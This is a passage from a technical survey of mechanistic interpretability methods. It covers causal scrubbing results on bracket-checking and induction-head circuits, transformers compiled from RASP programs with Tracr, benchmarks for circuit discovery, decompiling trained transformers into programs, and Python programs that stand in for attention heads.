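An almost empty hypothesis can score 100 percent. If the graph I has a single node, "is the string balanced?", and the map sends it to the whole network, scrubbing can only swap outputs between strings with the same answer. The loss cannot change, so we learn nothing about the network from the perfect score.

Each additional claim allows more swaps, often stacked several layers deep, and every swap that isn't quite harmless hurts performance somewhat. In the bracket checker, the losses added up. The loss was 0.53 with the second claim, 0.68 with the third, and 1.22 with both, almost exactly the sum of the two. A score therefore means little unless one knows how much the hypothesis claims, and it can drop from 93 to 72 percent even when the hypothesis gains real detail.

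### Induction heads

An induction head completes a phrase that has appeared before. If a story mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley" next, because it splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley".

In the textbook account, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, two heads do this together. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of the first "ley" stores the fact that "urs" preceded it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "ley". The induction head's query therefore comes from the embedding of the current token, its key from the previous-token head, and its value (the information it copies) from the embedding of the token it attends to.

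*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), a companion post by the same team, tests this account on a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward layers. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads, and head 0.0 looked like a previous-token head. The team used text from OpenWebText but scored only the predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help after them. The shares recovered are lower when all tokens are included.

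The baseline for the induction heads is stricter than the bracket checker's. The team ran the two induction heads on a different text and left the rest of the model alone, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The recovered shares below are percentages of this 0.053 difference, so they measure how much of the induction heads' own contribution survives and are not comparable with the 72 percent for brackets.

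Each test keeps the information specified in the hypothesis and replaces the induction heads' other inputs with those from another text. The team scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then all at once.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the first layer's typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
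| Also matches on three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Gives three of them a hand-written pattern | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for exceptions in the fourth | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account recovered only 35 percent. Some of the researchers behind an earlier paper on induction heads guessed roughly this score when the team described the experiment to them.

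The account leaves out that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, and so add something fairly predictable to its embedding before the second layer. The induction heads probably rely on that addition, but the textbook test replaced it with one from an unrelated text. The first repair to the hypothesis keeps the addition but still takes the first layer's attention patterns from the unrelated text, so the induction heads cannot use any information those patterns contain about the current text.

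The second repair lets the heads match on the current token and the two before it. In the example, "D" matches as well as "urs", which makes "ley" a more likely continuation. A later study of a larger model suggests that induction heads really do this. Saanum (2025) examined five of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, using patterns in which the same token had been followed by different tokens. The heads generally used the context before the repeated token to attend to the right successor and ignore the wrong ones. The textbook account therefore scored low at least partly because it omits this use of context, and not only because the test is harsh.

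The next two rows contain the second use of a hand-written surrogate. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 tend to attend to other copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every "Democratic" so far. In the first layer, all copies of a token supply the same information, so attending only to the current position would give the same result. But an attention pattern from another text would point to the wrong positions, because the copies are in different places there. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact brought the total to 91 percent, but it left what they do unexplained.

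So the team wrote the simplest possible attention pattern for the three heads, in which every position attends only to itself (A<sub>ii</sub> = 1 and every other weight is 0). They rewrote each head's output as its output under this pattern plus a remainder, and took the remainder from the other text. The share recovered for the queries rose from 87 to 97 percent, one point below the figure with the heads intact. The total was only 86 percent because the team went back to the earlier hypothesis for the keys.

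This is a much better result for a surrogate than the one in the bracket checker, because there was more to lose. The hypotheses with and without the surrogate differed by ten points. However, the result covers only what these heads contribute to the induction heads' queries. For example, Head 0.2 also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which the hand-written pattern cannot reproduce.

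The previous-token head behaves unusually around certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The last repair therefore sorts positions into typical and atypical ones for this head, and scrubbing swaps the head's attention patterns only between positions of the same kind.

The first two repairs mainly let more information through, which usually raises the score whether or not anyone knows what the information is for. The rise from 35 to 86 percent therefore doesn't show a steady growth in understanding. The induction post describes its final hypotheses as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person. Because the 86 percent hypothesis made a definite claim about the three heads, the team still preferred it to the 91 percent one.

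In every row of the table, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured score was 35 percent. If that pattern held for longer explanations, ten steps that each scored 90 percent would together score about 35 percent.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing can give an explanation a higher score than it deserves, and may also score a good explanation too low. Redwood Research listed several ways that scores can end up too high, and the team's own experiments provide examples.

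Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because both allow the same swaps. If they only usually occur together, it slightly penalises a hypothesis that confuses them. The team's first hypothesis about the bracket checker was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 test for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets without checking the first bracket. It recovered 88 percent, and the team could not tell from that figure that a better hypothesis would recover 93 percent.

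Swaps also require an exact match. If a component represents a continuous quantity, such as temperature, researchers can't swap inputs for which that quantity is only nearly the same. The data may also contain no match at all. For example, probably only one web page has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. The procedure could then only swap that page with itself, which wouldn't test anything.

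Circuits that cancel each other are another problem. A network may use a rule of thumb that sometimes misfires, together with a second circuit that counteracts it. On data where the rule works, the second circuit only makes the network's predictions worse. An explanation that leaves out this circuit scores better when scrubbing disrupts it, and the improvement can hide the explanation's omission of something useful. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small is one such counteracting circuit.

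Finally, the swaps can remove harmful noise. The team made its third claim about the bracket checker more specific by drawing several parts of each position's signal from different strings. This should have lowered the share recovered, but it rose from 77 to 84 percent. The signal at a position sometimes contained a false alarm, and mixing parts from several strings diluted it. The team did not accept the improvement as legitimate and suggested adding an adversary who could insist on drawing the parts from the same string whenever the hypothesis also allowed that.

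*Causal Scrubbing* made these points mostly in general terms. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, tested them on small artificial programs whose workings were known exactly. The method did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. There were 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had no error, and neither did the one that only swapped the first two digits. The others did worse the more intermediate sums they got wrong.

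Another program took two numbers between 1 and 9 and checked whether 1/x<sub>0</sub> < 1/x<sub>1</sub>. The hypothesis was that it checked whether x<sub>0</sub> > x<sub>1</sub>. The two tests always agree for positive numbers, so both explanations scored perfectly, even though the program divides and the hypothesis doesn't. The tests can disagree when a number is negative. If x<sub>0</sub> is 2 and x<sub>1</sub> is −1, then x<sub>0</sub> > x<sub>1</sub> is true but 1/x<sub>0</sub> < 1/x<sub>1</sub> is false.

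One of the method's authors replied that the hypothesis was just too vague, because it had a single node for the whole calculation and didn't specify the steps inside. If it had listed the steps of one sorting method and the network had used another, scrubbing would have detected the difference. This is fair, and the digit-adding experiment supports it. But the researcher must still remember that a node labelled "x<sub>0</sub> > x<sub>1</sub>" stands for any procedure with that result. The replaceability axioms of Palumbo and colleagues have the same weakness.

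Scheurer and colleagues also found a false pass that this reply doesn't cover. A program was supposed to add up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, but it always gave an answer 2 too high. The hypothesis, wrongly, was that the program ignored the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaced that number at random:

- In half of the runs the replacement was the same, and the answer was still 2 too high.
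- In a quarter, −1 replaced 1, which lowered the answer by 2 and made it correct.
- In the remaining quarter, 1 replaced −1, and the answer was 4 too high.

The average error was 2, the same as before, so a false hypothesis recovered 100 percent. Shuffled labels gave an error of 6, so not every hypothesis would have scored this well. Gains on some inputs had cancelled losses on others, which can happen only if the original program makes mistakes, as language models often do when predicting the next word.

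Looking at each input separately would have revealed the problem. Another remedy is to search for the worst set of swaps the hypothesis allows, instead of averaging over random ones. The team chose the average loss so that noise inside the network would not count against a good explanation of why it performs well.

### What the authors concluded

When the method appeared, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda welcomed the attempt at rigour but worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". The induction experiments give his worry some support. Errors multiplied in them, so an explanation made of many nearly correct steps could get a score that looks like failure.

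A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. The scores he quoted for the two explanations were lower than those in the post. He had considered such explanations "seriously, problematically incomplete" but was now "much more agnostic".

In a later review of the post, he was surer of what the work had shown. He called it a solid contribution that mainly produced negative results. He wrote that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described, and that a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 small handles the John and Mary sentences had also done only moderately well. Partly because of these results, the team abandoned interpretability within months, and he was glad it did. As far as he knew, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation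 of a network that wasn't a toy.

The scores alone can't support that conclusion if nobody knows what a given score means. Better evidence comes from the specific omissions that scrubbing revealed, such as the three-token matching, and from the full account of the bracket checker doing worse than a constant guess. But both concern small models, and the team's failure to find faithful explanations of these models doesn't show that others will fail on larger ones.

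Shlegeris also thought that few people had built on the method. He gave three reasons: it is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field aren't very interested in checking whether explanations are faithful. In reply, Lawrence Chan agreed that the unflattering scores had discouraged people, but listed several uses. He had checked published explanations of networks that do modular addition with his own version of the method, and they held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. ACDC, a method that automatically searches a network for the connections behind a behaviour, was also inspired in part by causal scrubbing, according to one of its authors.

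The successes on Chan's list came from toy or very small models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's view of larger ones. Shlegeris now advises researchers who study models' internals to stop measuring faithfulness and instead test whether their techniques help with a practical task.

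## Transformers compiled from known programs, and programs extracted from trained ones

Redwood Research's full account of the bracket checker recovered 72 percent. It was hard to tell whether that was a good score, partly because nobody had the true account to compare it with. Scheurer and colleagues avoided this problem by scrubbing small artificial programs. The same approach works with real transformers if researchers write the program first and then build a network that runs it. It is harder to start with a trained network and find a program that can replace all of it.

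### RASP and Tracr

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Weiss and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, summarise how it works. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables come ready-made: `tokens` holds the input itself and `indices` holds the position numbers. A program builds new variables from these with three kinds of operation:

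- An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does.
- `select` compares positions and produces a table of which positions each one should read from. It resembles an attention pattern in which every entry is simply yes or no.
- `aggregate` takes such a table and averages a variable over the chosen positions, as an attention head does.

The following program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

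```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns a program like this into the weights of a transformer. In outline, it does the following:

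1. It draws the program as a graph and lists the values each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
2. It translates each operation separately. An elementwise operation becomes a feedforward layer, which often works as a lookup table. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head. Tracr makes the head's scores so large that the chosen positions share almost all the attention equally.
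3. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
4. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use, and fills in the weights.

The example network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. A feedforward layer computes `is_x`, and an attention head then computes `frac_prevs`. An attention head has to attend to something even when the program selects nothing, so Tracr adds a start token for it to attend to in that case. Apart from details like this, a person can read the whole computation from the residual stream, because every dimension has a label.

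### Checking methods against a known answer

Researchers can use a compiled network to check whether a test of understanding works, because they know which program the network runs. A good test should give that program a high score and a different program with the same output a lower one. If both programs get the same score, the test does not show how the network works.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest compiling individual parts and inserting them into trained networks. They point to the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023, where replacing some components with idealised versions could improve performance. They call this strong evidence for the explanation.

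So far, researchers have mostly used compiled networks to test the narrower question of whether a method can find the components and connections that a program uses. This set of connections is called a circuit. ACDC, the search method partly inspired by causal scrubbing, looks for a circuit by working backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a different, "corrupted" input and measures how much further the network's output moves from the original. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection for good.

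When the true circuit is known, researchers can score such a method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested ACDC on two Tracr networks, one that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens and one that reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but when it replaced them with zeros, it found both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This is awkward because researchers trust zero ablation less on trained networks. It probably works so well here because unused components in a compiled network usually output exactly zero already, so setting them to zero changes nothing.

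A perfect score on compiled networks can therefore be easy to get. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 1.0 on four Tracr tasks. In that test, part of an attention head belonged to the true circuit if it wrote anything non-trivial to the residual stream. A method could therefore score perfectly by distinguishing active parts from inactive ones, without working out what any head does.

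Unlike Tracr networks, in which most weights are zero, trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own labelled dimensions and often store several features in superposition. RASP also has no natural way to express an attention head that makes one word somewhat more likely and another somewhat less, which is much of what heads in language models do. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method could also fail on compiled networks because it relies on something only trained networks have.

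### Training a network to keep a program's structure

Squeezing a compiled network's variables into fewer dimensions, so that they have to overlap, can make the network more realistic. Lindner and colleagues did this by training a projection of the residual stream while keeping the other weights fixed. The training loss penalised differences between the compressed network and the original, both in the final output and in the output of each layer. The network that counts "x" tokens worked as well with six dimensions as with fourteen.

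The same compression changed how a sorting network works. The network's program finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller, then moves the number there. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible place in the list, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change. Because the program no longer described the network exactly, it also no longer gave an exact right answer for testing other methods.

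Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new networks to keep a program's structure. They began with an existing technique called interchange intervention training. Each component of the compiled network gets a counterpart in the new network, and training then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the compiled network on the base, but give one component the activation it has on the source.
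3. Make the same swap at the counterpart in the new network.
4. Adjust the new network's weights to bring the two outputs closer together.

This method uses resampling ablation as a training signal. Its weakness is that it never resamples components that have no counterpart in the program. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2 and only one of the new network's three components has a counterpart. That component may do only part of the calculation while the other two do the rest, and the network will still answer correctly.

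Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the training closes this gap. It also swaps components without counterparts and penalises the network if doing so makes its answer wrong. Training continued until the network passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Components outside the intended circuit often affected the output in networks trained the older way, but had little effect in the strictly trained ones, where components inside the circuit had a large effect.

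The resulting collection has 86 networks, 85 of which use Tracr programs. The other uses a simplified version of the published circuit for the John and Mary sentences. In one example from the collection, the strictly trained network's weights were distributed much like those of a normally trained network, but the compiled network's weights were not. ACDC's results on strictly trained networks also resembled its results on normal networks more closely than its results on compiled networks did.

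Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced each component's output with its average, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros instead, others mattered too. They also regard this second method, zero ablation, as unreliable. The discrepancy may have a harmless explanation, because strict training allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant on every input. Swapping or averaging outputs leaves that constant in place, while zeroing removes it.

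Gupta and colleagues then compared five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components to keep. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown either method to be clearly better. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap without making it, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Its basic form did badly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

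This ranking may not carry over to other networks. The strictly trained networks had very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may explain why gradient-based methods did worse. They had also learned to respond correctly to swaps, which ACDC uses in its search. Gupta and colleagues call the collection a worst-case analysis, by which they mean that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on the most advanced language models. But a method that fails because of unusually small gradients could still do better on a network without them.

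Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the strict training to 30 further programs, but only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. They also trained a graph neural network on some known circuits to recognise which connections belong to a circuit. Its median AUC was 0.946 on 16 cases it had not trained on, and 0.926 when it could not pass information between neighbouring connections, so most of its success did not depend on the graph. Its accuracy would matter most on real-world transformers, but it cannot yet be checked there because the researchers know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for such a model.

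### Telling six algorithms apart

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used compiled networks for a test that comes closer to addressing what the parts compute. They wrote six RASP programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting.

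They compiled all six programs and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so comparing only the networks' answers could hardly distinguish the six algorithms.

Sun and Toneva compared the networks' internal activations instead. Given two networks, their method makes a variant of the first that should use the same algorithm. It then checks whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second network's, measuring how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other. If all three use the same algorithm, either result should be equally likely. The method repeats this in both directions with many variants. If s is the number of times a network was closer to its own variant, over n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

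congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

A score of 1 means the activations do not distinguish the two networks. A score of 0 means each network was either always or never closer to its own variant.

Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The method therefore ruled out false matches that comparing accuracy would have missed, and it gave intermediate scores to programs that share a general approach.

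The method did this without identifying any of the algorithms, so it can show that two networks work alike but not how either one works. Sun and Toneva also tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia models with the John and Mary sentences. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. This check is weaker than the one with compiled networks, because it relies on other researchers' interpretation for the correct answer.

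### Translating a trained network into a program

Researchers first tried to recover RASP programs from networks that Tracr had made. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover them from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method rewrites the whole network as a program, then shortens it as much as possible.

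The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect in which attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1, as in a real transformer. A `select` line contains a matrix that scores pairs of positions, an elementwise line may contain any function, and a final `project` line turns variables into scores for each possible output token.

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. In the first layer, the residual stream at position i is E t<sub>i</sub> + P p<sub>i</sub>. Here t<sub>i</sub> identifies the token, p<sub>i</sub> identifies the position, and E and P are the matrices that embed them. If W combines a head's query and key weights, the head's score for reading from position j splits into four terms:

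(E t<sub>i</sub> + P p<sub>i</sub>)ᵀ W (E t<sub>j</sub> + P p<sub>j</sub>) = t<sub>i</sub>ᵀ(EᵀWE)t<sub>j</sub> + t<sub>i</sub>ᵀ(EᵀWP)p<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>i</sub>ᵀ(PᵀWE)t<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>i</sub>ᵀ(PᵀWP)p<sub>j</sub>

Each term becomes a `select` line, and its matrix is much easier to read than W. The rows and columns of W correspond to unnamed directions in the residual stream, while EᵀWE has one entry for each pair of tokens and PᵀWP has one for each pair of positions. For instance, if the largest entries of PᵀWP lie just off the diagonal, the head attends to the previous position.

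The head's output then splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become two new variables. The next layer has to compare all these variables with one another, so the number of variables multiplies from layer to layer. A network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a network with four such layers becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. By the same formula, GPT-2 small would need about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> lines.

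Layer normalisation stands in the way of an exact translation. This step rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the whole stream at that position. The terms then no longer contribute separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed scaling can take its place:

(x − x̄)γ / √(σ² + ε) + β → (x − x̄)γ′ + β

On the left, x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the stream's values x, and γ, β and ε are constants. The right side omits the variance and uses a new constant, γ′. If the two sides were equal, the program would reproduce the network's output exactly. In practice, the method learns γ′ and measures how much the network's behaviour changes.

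### Shortening the program

Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. Training pushes the gates to close while penalising any change in the network's output. A closed gate replaces whatever passed through the connection with a learned constant. Pruning starts with whole components, then moves to finer paths only within those that remain, which avoids writing out the full 16-million-line program. When the task is to find the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrink to the same three lines.

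Next, the method tries to split each feedforward layer that takes several inputs into separate functions of one input each, which it fits from scratch. It then tries to replace the learned functions and matrices with entries from a library of simple, named operations called primitives. One matrix primitive selects matching tokens, and another selects the previous position. One function primitive replaces the largest value in a list with 1 and every other value with 0.

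Only 34 percent of the matrices in `select` lines, 30 percent of those in `project` lines, and 19 percent of the feedforward functions were replaced. Training pushes the entries of the other matrices towards zeros and whole numbers to make them clearer. A person then has to interpret the remaining matrices and functions from heatmaps and sample inputs.

The final check is a substitution test that replaces the entire network with the program. The program matches the network on an input only if it makes the same prediction at every position scored during training. Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched on at least 90 percent of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens but tested the programs on inputs of up to 150.

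One extracted program handles strings of brackets nested at most four deep. It comes from a one-layer network that has to state, after each bracket, which symbols could come next. With clearer names, and without a line that only copies values, the program is:

```
shares = aggregate(all positions so far, tokens)
scores = f(shares)
allowed = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line spreads attention evenly and so calculates what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Call these shares a, b and s. From sample inputs, Huang and colleagues worked out that f applies three rules:

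- An opening bracket is allowed if a − b < 4s.
- A closing bracket is allowed if a > b.
- The string may end if a = b.

The start marker appears once, so s is the share of a single token, and (a − b)/s is the current depth. After two opening brackets and one closing one, a is 1/2, b and s are both 1/4, and the depth is 1. The program then allows either bracket next, but not the end of the string. Head 0.0 in Redwood Research's bracket checker calculated a similar share.

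The program is short partly because f is still a learned function. The test ran f itself, not the three rules people wrote to describe it, so the 90 percent threshold applies to the program with f inside it. To test the rules in the same way, someone would have to write them into the program in place of f.

### Where decompilation succeeded

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues expected to extract programs only from networks that handle longer inputs. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each task they searched over many training settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs. In the table below, a network counts as handling longer inputs if it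 was at least 90 percent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Kind of task | Handles longer inputs? | Tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The method succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where the network handled longer inputs and on none of the other six. The three algorithmic tasks it failed on were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s.

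The split is less clear across networks trained from different random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On one task, none of the ten reached 90 percent accuracy on the longest inputs, but two yielded programs. On another, all ten did, but only seven yielded programs.

Part of the split also comes from how Huang and colleagues measured success. A network that fails on long inputs makes erratic mistakes there, and a program has to reproduce those mistakes to match it. To check this, they took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and tested programs on short inputs only. Three of the six could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not, so those three were already complex on inputs they handled well.

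Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks, which may rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program can describe. That is plausible for addition, where the network was only 50 percent accurate even on short inputs, but less convincing for the bracket languages. The method worked for strings nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for a depth of 3, where the network was perfectly accurate at every length tested. A short program for depth 3 does exist, because changing the number in the rule for depth 4 produces one. Either the depth-3 network works differently from the others or the fixed scaling could not capture what it does.

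Most of the decompiled networks solve their task almost perfectly, so any correct program would match them, just as any correct solver would have matched the 2-SAT network. The evidence that a program uses the network's method therefore comes from how the researchers obtained it. They started from an exact translation and mostly removed parts of it, but they also fitted new constants and functions. When they simplified the remaining matrices, they trained them on the task itself and only checked that the program still closely matched the network. Some of what the program does may therefore come from this fitting rather than from the network.

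Decompiling the ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program each time. The networks may all have learned the same algorithm, but a decompiling procedure that always searches for the shortest correct program could also give identical results. Decompiling networks built from deliberately roundabout programs, such as Sun and Toneva's variants, would help distinguish these possibilities.

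Replacing learned parts with primitives can also reduce accuracy. For the task of finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved bit strings, one program's match with its network fell from 92 to 80 percent. For a counting task, another program's match fell from 94 to 86 percent. Both ended below the threshold, although networks with other architectures gave acceptable programs for the same tasks. Across all the decompiled networks, the average match after the replacements was 95 percent.

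### What this implies for language models

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method would work on a language model. They think a simple program is unlikely to express an entire language model, because the training text covers so much grammar and knowledge of the world. Their pipeline also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models have replaced. But they think a language model could contain short programs for particular tasks, such as induction heads.

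In the copying tasks, when every token in the string is different, the extracted program is the textbook induction mechanism, and every operation in it is a primitive. When tokens may repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens does, the program has to match on two tokens instead of one. When tokens may repeat freely, the network fails on longer strings and the method finds no program.

Ordinary text repeats both words and pairs of words, so it is closer to the hardest of these tasks. This is consistent with the textbook mechanism's low score in Redwood Research's induction tests. A program extracted from a network trained on one clean task may describe part of what a language model does, but the parts it leaves out could account for much of the model's behaviour. In language models, Hayes and colleagues replace only the attention patterns of individual heads.

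## Python programs in place of attention heads

Huang and colleagues translate a whole network into one program, while Hayes and colleagues describe each attention head separately. The programs from Hayes and colleagues supply only the attention weights A<sub>ij</sub>, and the network still computes the information v<sub>j</sub> that those weights combine. A successful program therefore explains which tokens a head attends to, but not what information the head takes from them or what it does with that information.

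### Writing the programs

The method has three steps:

1. Run the network on randomly chosen stories and record the head's attention patterns.
2. Give a language model a summary of these patterns and ask it for Python programs that would produce them from the text alone.
3. Run the programs on other stories and rank them by how closely they match the head.

The programs cost about $150 to produce. An early version of the project, described by Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, gives an idea of what such programs look like. In one of them, almost every token attends to the token after it. With shorter variable names, its core is:

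```
for i in range(1, n - 1):
    A[i, i + 1] = 1
A[0, 0] = 1
A[n - 1, 0] = 1
```

The last two lines make the first and last tokens attend to the first token. This program could only suit a model like BERT, which reads in both directions, because a head in GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens. Another program passes the sentence to a grammar parser and links each word to the words that depend on it. That rule is easy to read, but grammar parsers are usually trained models, so the program may rely on another neural network for part of its computation.

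### Scoring a program by overlap

Hayes and colleagues compare a program's pattern with the head's by intersection over union (IoU). For two tables of fractional weights, the usual form of this score takes the smaller weight in each cell, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger weights:

IoU = Σ<sub>ij</sub> min(A<sub>ij</sub>, B<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>ij</sub> max(A<sub>ij</sub>, B<sub>ij</sub>)

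Here A is the head's attention pattern and B is the program's. In this example, the text is "Tim ran home" and the program makes every token attend to the first one. The head's weights below are invented.

| Position | Head's weights on "Tim", "ran", "home" | Program's weights | Sum of smaller | Sum of larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tim" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "ran" | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
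| "home" | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The totals are 2.4 and 3.6, so the IoU is 0.67. The first row matches automatically because the first token can attend only to itself.

Since every row adds up to 1, a program that puts a share s of the attention in the right places has an IoU of s / (2 − s). In the example, s is 0.8. An IoU of 0.75 means that about 86 percent of the attention is in the right places, and an IoU of 0.40 means about 57 percent.

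According to the abstract, fewer than 1,000 programs reach an average IoU above 75 percent on the 1,520 heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. But the main text gives two of the averages as 69 and 74 percent, while the appendix gives them as 61 and 67 percent. Either way, a substantial fraction of heads score below 40 percent. BERT, the fourth model, does worst, and most of its heads have low scores.

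The program that best fits a head is rarely the one the language model wrote for it. For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8 percent), a program written for another head fits better. This might be because many heads do similar things, so a good program for one also fits others. But it also means that the best program usually came from searching a large library rather than from studying the head's patterns and writing down what it does, which is the step that most resembles explaining the head. In a large enough library, some program will match most patterns fairly well, whether or not it describes the rule the head follows.

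### Attention to the first token

The overlap score treats all attention as equally important, which is a problem when attention has little effect. A head's weights must add up to 1 at every position, so when there is nothing useful to read, many heads tend to put most of their attention on the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the information a head takes from that token can be close to zero, so that attending to it adds almost nothing to the stream.

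Suppose this is true of "Tim" in the example. At "home", the head then collects 0.3 v<sub>ran</sub> + 0.1 v<sub>home</sub>, while the program collects nothing. The program has the same effect as deleting the head, even though it puts 80 percent of the attention in the right places. For a head that keeps 90 percent of its attention on the first token, the same program would have an IoU of about 0.82 and could still discard everything the head contributes.

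Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of head is common. In Llama-3B, a few recurring programs are the best fit for nearly all heads, and in the caption to these results they mention tokens that mainly attend to the first token "but occasionally implement some other function". A simple program can score well on such a head while missing the other function.

### Inserting the programs

For the substitution test, Hayes and colleagues sorted the heads by IoU and replaced the best-fitting ones first. With a quarter of the heads replaced (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B), perplexity on TinyStories rose by an average of 16 percent across the three models, or about 0.15 nats of loss. This is a best case for that many heads, because the test left out all the heads that the programs describe badly and used the same dataset the programs were derived from.

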